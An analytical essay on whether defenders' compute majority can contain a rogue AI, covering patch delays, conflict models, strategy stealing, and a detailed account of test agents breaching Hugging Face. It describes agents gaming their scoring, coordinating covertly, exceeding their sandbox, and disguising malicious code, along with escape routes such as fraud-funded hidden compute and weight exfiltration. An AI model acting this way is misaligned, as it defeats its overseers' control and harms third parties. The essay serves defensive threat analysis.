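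However, the guarantee is narrow. It covers 239 points of entry into the libraries, in a modeled environment of Linux on RISC-V processors (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for one complete x86 program, and the security firm Zellic believes it is the first such proof published.

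A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. One of the flaws on Anthropic's list let people bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator rights. A proof that Rocket.Chat never crashes would not have ruled that out. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone first has to write down exactly what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think this step has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. Claude did produce such a proof for zlib, the data-compression code in the Linux kernel, but zlib, unlike most software, already had a precise published standard to compare it with.

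### From a finished fix to a protected machine

A fix can exist for a long time before it protects anyone. Anthropic counts 629 fixes that maintainers have released, but warns that people may not have installed them widely. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, also discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the versions they release to users. Finding such gaps used to be very hard and is now very easy, for attackers as well as defenders.

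Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues about a flaw, in an article summarised by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Open-source developers often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch, but their discussions and code changes can reveal it. Using more compute to find flaws could therefore make operators who are slow to install patches less safe, because every fix gives attackers another clue.

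Xiao and colleagues' 2026 figure of 19 days for Firefox is a software maker's release delay, and their figure of about a week for Windows Autopatch is a managed service's schedule. Neither is much evidence about neglected machines.

If installation takes 30 days on average at a constant rate, about 350,000 of the 950,000 defended machines are still open a month after the patch comes out, and 47,000 after three months. With an average of seven days, about 13,000 are open after a month. Finding the flaw sooner doesn't change these numbers. Compute could help by testing patches on copies of an organisation's systems, since operators often delay updates for fear of breaking something. It would help less with medical devices and factory equipment, which operators may be able to restart only at certain times.

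## What a compute majority is worth against a rogue AI

Slow patching gives an attacker of any size a way in. How far the attacker then gets, and how much the defenders' majority limits it, depends on which model describes the conflict. The table gives each model's results for a rogue AI with 5% of all machines against defenders with 95%.

| Model | What the rogue AI needs in order to win | What the majority contributes |
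|---|---|---|
| Square law | Machines more than 361 times as effective | A near-decisive advantage if defenders fight as one force, but the 361 falls to 361/N if they fight in N equal parts |
| Linear law | Machines more than 19 times as effective | An advantage in proportion to numbers, which splitting up does not reduce |
| Contagion | A reproduction number above one | About eleven days, if each infected machine at first infects one other per day |
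| Contest for control, no share threshold | To take machines faster than defenders retake them, by any margin | Time |
| Contest for control, share threshold | To be more than 19 times as good, if effectiveness grows in proportion to share | Victory, unless the AI is that much better |
| Race to find flaws | To find one useful flaw first | With 100 flaws, the AI finds 5 first on average, instead of 50 in an even race |

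Winning means different things in different rows. Under Lanchester's laws and in the contests for control, the loser ends up with nothing. An AI that wins in the contagion model may only keep a lasting share of the machines, and one that wins the race only gets a way in.

A compute majority is worth a lot if the attacker can't replace its losses, as under Lanchester's laws, or if machines become more effective as their side grows. If the attacker can replace its losses by capturing machines and gains nothing from size, the majority only delays the attacker.

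### How much compute a rogue AI could hold

The 5% in the example is far more than a rogue AI could easily steal. The research group Epoch AI measures AI computing power in H100 equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In January 2026 it put the world total at over 15 million, drawing more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the total has grown at the same rate, it was about 35 million by December 2026.

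Five percent of that is 1.75 million H100 equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre had about 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, the largest would have about 1.7 million by December 2026, so a rogue AI with 5% of the world's AI compute would need roughly as much hardware as the largest data centre. Both totals are extrapolations, but even if they were wrong by half, nobody could hide that much hardware in one place.

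In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered how a rogue AI might get compute without a data centre of its own. In its "rogue replication" scenario, the AI earns money through online fraud, rents or buys chips through front companies and spreads itself over many hidden clusters. METR found no decisive barrier to this. If the AI made $200 million a year and an H100 cost $2 an hour to rent, it could run about 11,000 of them continuously, or 0.03% of the world total.

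Stealing processor time from ordinary computers would probably yield less. If an AI captured 1.6 million machines, as many as the Emotet botnet infected, and one in a hundred had a graphics processor with a tenth of an H100's computing power, it would have the equivalent of 1,600 H100s, or about 0.005% of the total.

Since 2024, models have copied themselves between servers in experiments, which makes the technical part of METR's scenario less speculative. There was still little sign of the motive in June 2026. METR (2026) reported that month that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, but that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

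Even 0.1% of the world's compute, or 35,000 H100 equivalents, would therefore be a lot for a hidden AI to have. Defenders would have 999 times as much. The advantage the AI needs would rise from 19 to 999 under the linear law, and from 361 to about a million under the square law. The defenders' chance of finding all 100 flaws first would rise from 0.6% to 90%. In the contagion model with cleaning and reinfection, the AI's smaller start would not change the final result.

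An AI could start with much more compute, without stealing any, by turning against its developer while running on the developer's chips. But Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so even this AI would start with a minority. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies. At least two companies, the developer and its cloud provider, could therefore switch such an AI off.

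### Copying the minority's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a general argument, taken from Jessica Taylor, for expecting a majority to keep its share. He supposes that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals differ from theirs, controls 1%. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group is as skilled as the AI at gaining influence. Nothing then distinguishes the AI's position from that of any group, so all 100 parties can expect equal shares, and humans would keep 99% on average.

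The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy, because the player could use any such strategy first. Here, each group of humans can do anything the AI can do with 1% of the resources.

The same reasoning covers the 95-to-5 example. Suppose that 19 groups of defenders and an AI each have 5% of the machines. Assume that all 20 players have the same finite set of options and that their final shares always add up to 100%. Such a game has an equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy, possibly a randomised one, and each player expects a 5% share. If the 19 groups play this strategy, the AI can expect no more than 5% whatever it does, because no player can gain by departing from an equilibrium alone. The defenders need to know the equilibrium strategy, but they don't need to see and copy the AI's.

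This guarantee covers only the AI's expected share. An AI with a 5% chance of taking everything and a 95% chance of getting nothing, as in the voter model of active defence, also has an expected share of 5%. People who care mostly about avoiding total defeat should find that much less reassuring than being certain to keep 95%.

The assumption of equal options is also hard to defend. Companies can search their own code for flaws as an attacker would, but they can't lawfully break into strangers' computers or finance themselves through fraud. An AI that works for people may also have to explain its plans and wait for approval, and people may reject a good plan they don't understand. The shares add up to one only if nobody destroys anything. An AI willing to wreck a power grid could demand concessions by threatening to do so, but defenders who depend on the grid could not make the same threat.

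Other differences favor the defenders. A rogue AI has to hide, so it can't openly sign contracts, hire staff or borrow money. It also has to compete with projects that buy chips legally. If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an AI that starts with 0.1% of it and adds no more stolen chips will have 0.04% after one year. To keep its share, it would have to double its stolen compute about every nine months. Meanwhile, developers would be using their much larger computers to train better models.

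*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* puts the case for the majority another way. Humanity starts with all the power, so it can lose control only by giving some up irreversibly. Assuming people don't want to do that, they would do it only by mistake. This argument is useful because it directs attention to particular mistakes, but it doesn't show that mistakes such as leaving one machine in 10,000 unpatched are unlikely.

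### First strikes, hiding and divided owners

An attacker that moves first can change the shares of compute before the defenders respond. When effectiveness grows in proportion to share, an AI that is as good as the defenders and starts with 5% of all compute would have to seize another 45% in a single strike to reach the 50% threshold. If it started with 0.1%, it would have to seize almost 50%. An AI four times as good has a threshold of 20%, so it would need another 15% if it started with 5%, or almost 20% if it started with 0.1%. A flaw in software that nearly everyone runs could make such a strike possible.

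But a strike of that size would reveal the attacker and the flaw at once. Defenders could disconnect networks, wipe captured machines and restore them from backups. Recovery is much easier if some machines run different software or stay offline, because defenders can safely start rebuilding from those. A first strike is therefore most dangerous when the AI needs its gains only briefly, or when the same flaw affects the backups.

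Hiding also helps the attacker, because defenders can't use superior numbers against machines they haven't found, and a hidden AI can choose when to reveal itself. But hiding limits how much computing power it gets from each machine. If it avoids notice by using only a tenth of each stolen chip's capacity, it needs ten times as many chips for the same work, and each one is another chance for an owner to discover it.

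Defenders also can't use all their compute for defense, because they need it to run search engines and software for banks and hospitals. A rogue AI could use everything it has for the attack. Suppose the AI has 0.1% of the world's compute and defenders spend 1% of theirs looking for flaws. Their advantage of 999 to 1 in total compute then shrinks to about 10 to 1 in the search for flaws. If there are 100 flaws, the AI finds about nine first. The defenders' chance of finding all 100 first is less than 1 in 10,000, compared with 90% if they used all their compute.

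In an emergency, defenders could move far more compute to security, but this reserve matters less if nobody knows there is an emergency. Defenders may also devote some compute to security permanently. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes OpenAI's decision to monitor all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools.

Ownership is another weakness. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If these companies fought separately under the square law, their strengths would add up as the sum of the squares of their shares. With five equal shares of 14.2%, and leaving out the many smaller owners, that gives

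5 × 14.2² / 5² ≈ 40.

An AI with 5% would thus need machines 40 times as effective, down from 361. Unequal shares would raise the figure somewhat.

Concentration also makes a response easier to coordinate, since five companies can agree more easily than five thousand. But it makes the capture of a single owner more serious. An AI that gained control of one of these fleets would go from a tiny share of the world's compute to about 14%. That is eight times what it would get from the largest data centre if that centre held 1.7% of the world total, and about three times if it held the 5% estimated above.

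Defenders can also lose their compute majority without a break-in, because much of their compute will run AI systems that may not be loyal. If a developer runs a million copies of one model and that model is willing to help a rogue AI, the developer's own chips could end up working for the rogue AI. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents recruited one another on their developer's computers. Using several unrelated models would reduce this risk, as would ensuring that a model can't control the means of stopping it.

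### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed large experiments testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The experiments used tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. About 30–40% of the target programs were unintentionally impossible to exploit in the required way, and some agents given these programs looked for ways to cheat.

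An agent looking for help began leaving messages in a shared system for installing software. Other agents found them, and within three hours 53 agents had posted. About 1,200 eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to try to learn how the test was scored.

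On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords or access keys on the public internet and posted them. The next morning it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the method and shared it, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Some became coordinators and assigned work. Others recruited agents that had little time left, asking them to run experiments that could help the group but would probably ruin those agents' own scores.

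In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several groups of Hugging Face machines. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

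The agents did not win by outnumbering anyone's machines. Their numbers mattered because they shared what they found. Suppose each of n agents makes q useful discoveries a day. If they work alone, each can use only its own, for a total of nq uses. If they share everything, each agent can use all nq discoveries, and the total is

n × nq = n²q.

If 700 agents share the weaknesses they find, the number of uses is multiplied by 700. Copying can therefore produce a square law even when no machine is destroyed. The factor of 700 is an upper limit, because 700 agents using the same weakness in the same server may gain little more than one agent would.

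METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But it is unsure how much of the coordination helped, and the agents never found the general method of cheating they wanted. Within hours of starting their message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they didn't submit them because they believed a checker would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had no such checker, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around something that didn't exist, which shows how copies of a model can share a mistake.

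The defenders shared information far more slowly than the agents, which had passed a new discovery to hundreds of others within hours. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not compare evidence and connect the attack to OpenAI's tests until 20 July.

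Agents were also easy to recruit. Of 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use. METR then had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, because its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and there were about 1,300 records, many millions of tokens long. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. Defenders with plenty of compute can investigate an incident like this quickly, but they need an AI they can trust to read the records.

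The incident is weak evidence about an AI trying to survive or take over, because these agents were trying to pass a test. In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about tampering with the records of their actions were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But not all of their deception was aimed at the scorer, since one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. An AI that expected people to fight back would probably have taken more care to avoid them.

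### Who could switch the agents off

Most of the agents stopped almost simultaneously, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven main coordinators METR identified had stopped by early that day. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so one event there could stop hundreds of them at once.

Hugging Face could only remove the agents' access. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that it did so on 13 July, two days after detecting the attack, with help from a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. That ended the break-in at Hugging Face but didn't stop the agents. Agents in OpenAI's tests continued to attack OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a group of its machines on 19 July. The same day, agents from a different model regained access using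 keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. These let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't have to keep a permanent foothold.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that the whole family of research models was shut down, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Control of the hardware was decisive once the company used it.

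OpenAI had physical control of every agent for the whole attack on Hugging Face but did not know that it needed to use it. A security alert on 27 June led responders to an earlier group of agents that had turned the same software system into a message board, but the staff on duty advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and switched to a clean one the next day. By 8 July, agents had built another message board.

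In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping the company's models faster. The system tracks all research work in which a model produces output, and it can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts output if it fails, so an attacker can't keep the models running simply by disabling it.

A halt that takes 35 seconds is fast enough to interrupt many escape attempts. At a gigabit per second, an AI could send about 4.4 gigabytes in that time, or 8% of a 54-gigabyte model. The halt would also have to stop any program already sending the file, because such a program can keep running without the model.

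In July, however, the delay was mostly in deciding to stop the agents. They reached the public internet on 8 July, and OpenAI did not begin containing them until twelve days later, so a 35-second switch would have made almost no difference. OpenAI's other changes address this delay more directly. Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Such a rule could have stopped the agents on the first day if the monitors had noticed them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

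Control of hardware matters well beyond one company because so much compute is in a few known places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, or about 0.5% per site on average. Owners or governments could cut the power to any of them, but that would be a crude way to stop an AI hidden among paying customers. If the AI used 1% of a site's chips, switching off the site would take 99 chips from everyone else for each one it took from the AI, so cloud companies need to know which customer to stop.

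The switch also works only on machines the defenders can reach. OpenAI's system covers its own research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy running elsewhere. A copy spread over cheap household devices would be the hardest to shut down, but also one of the weakest. Fifteen TV boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second in the Anthropic test. At that rate, a million boxes would produce about 26,000 tokens a second. If one H100 can produce 2,000 tokens a second with the same model, 13 H100s could match that.
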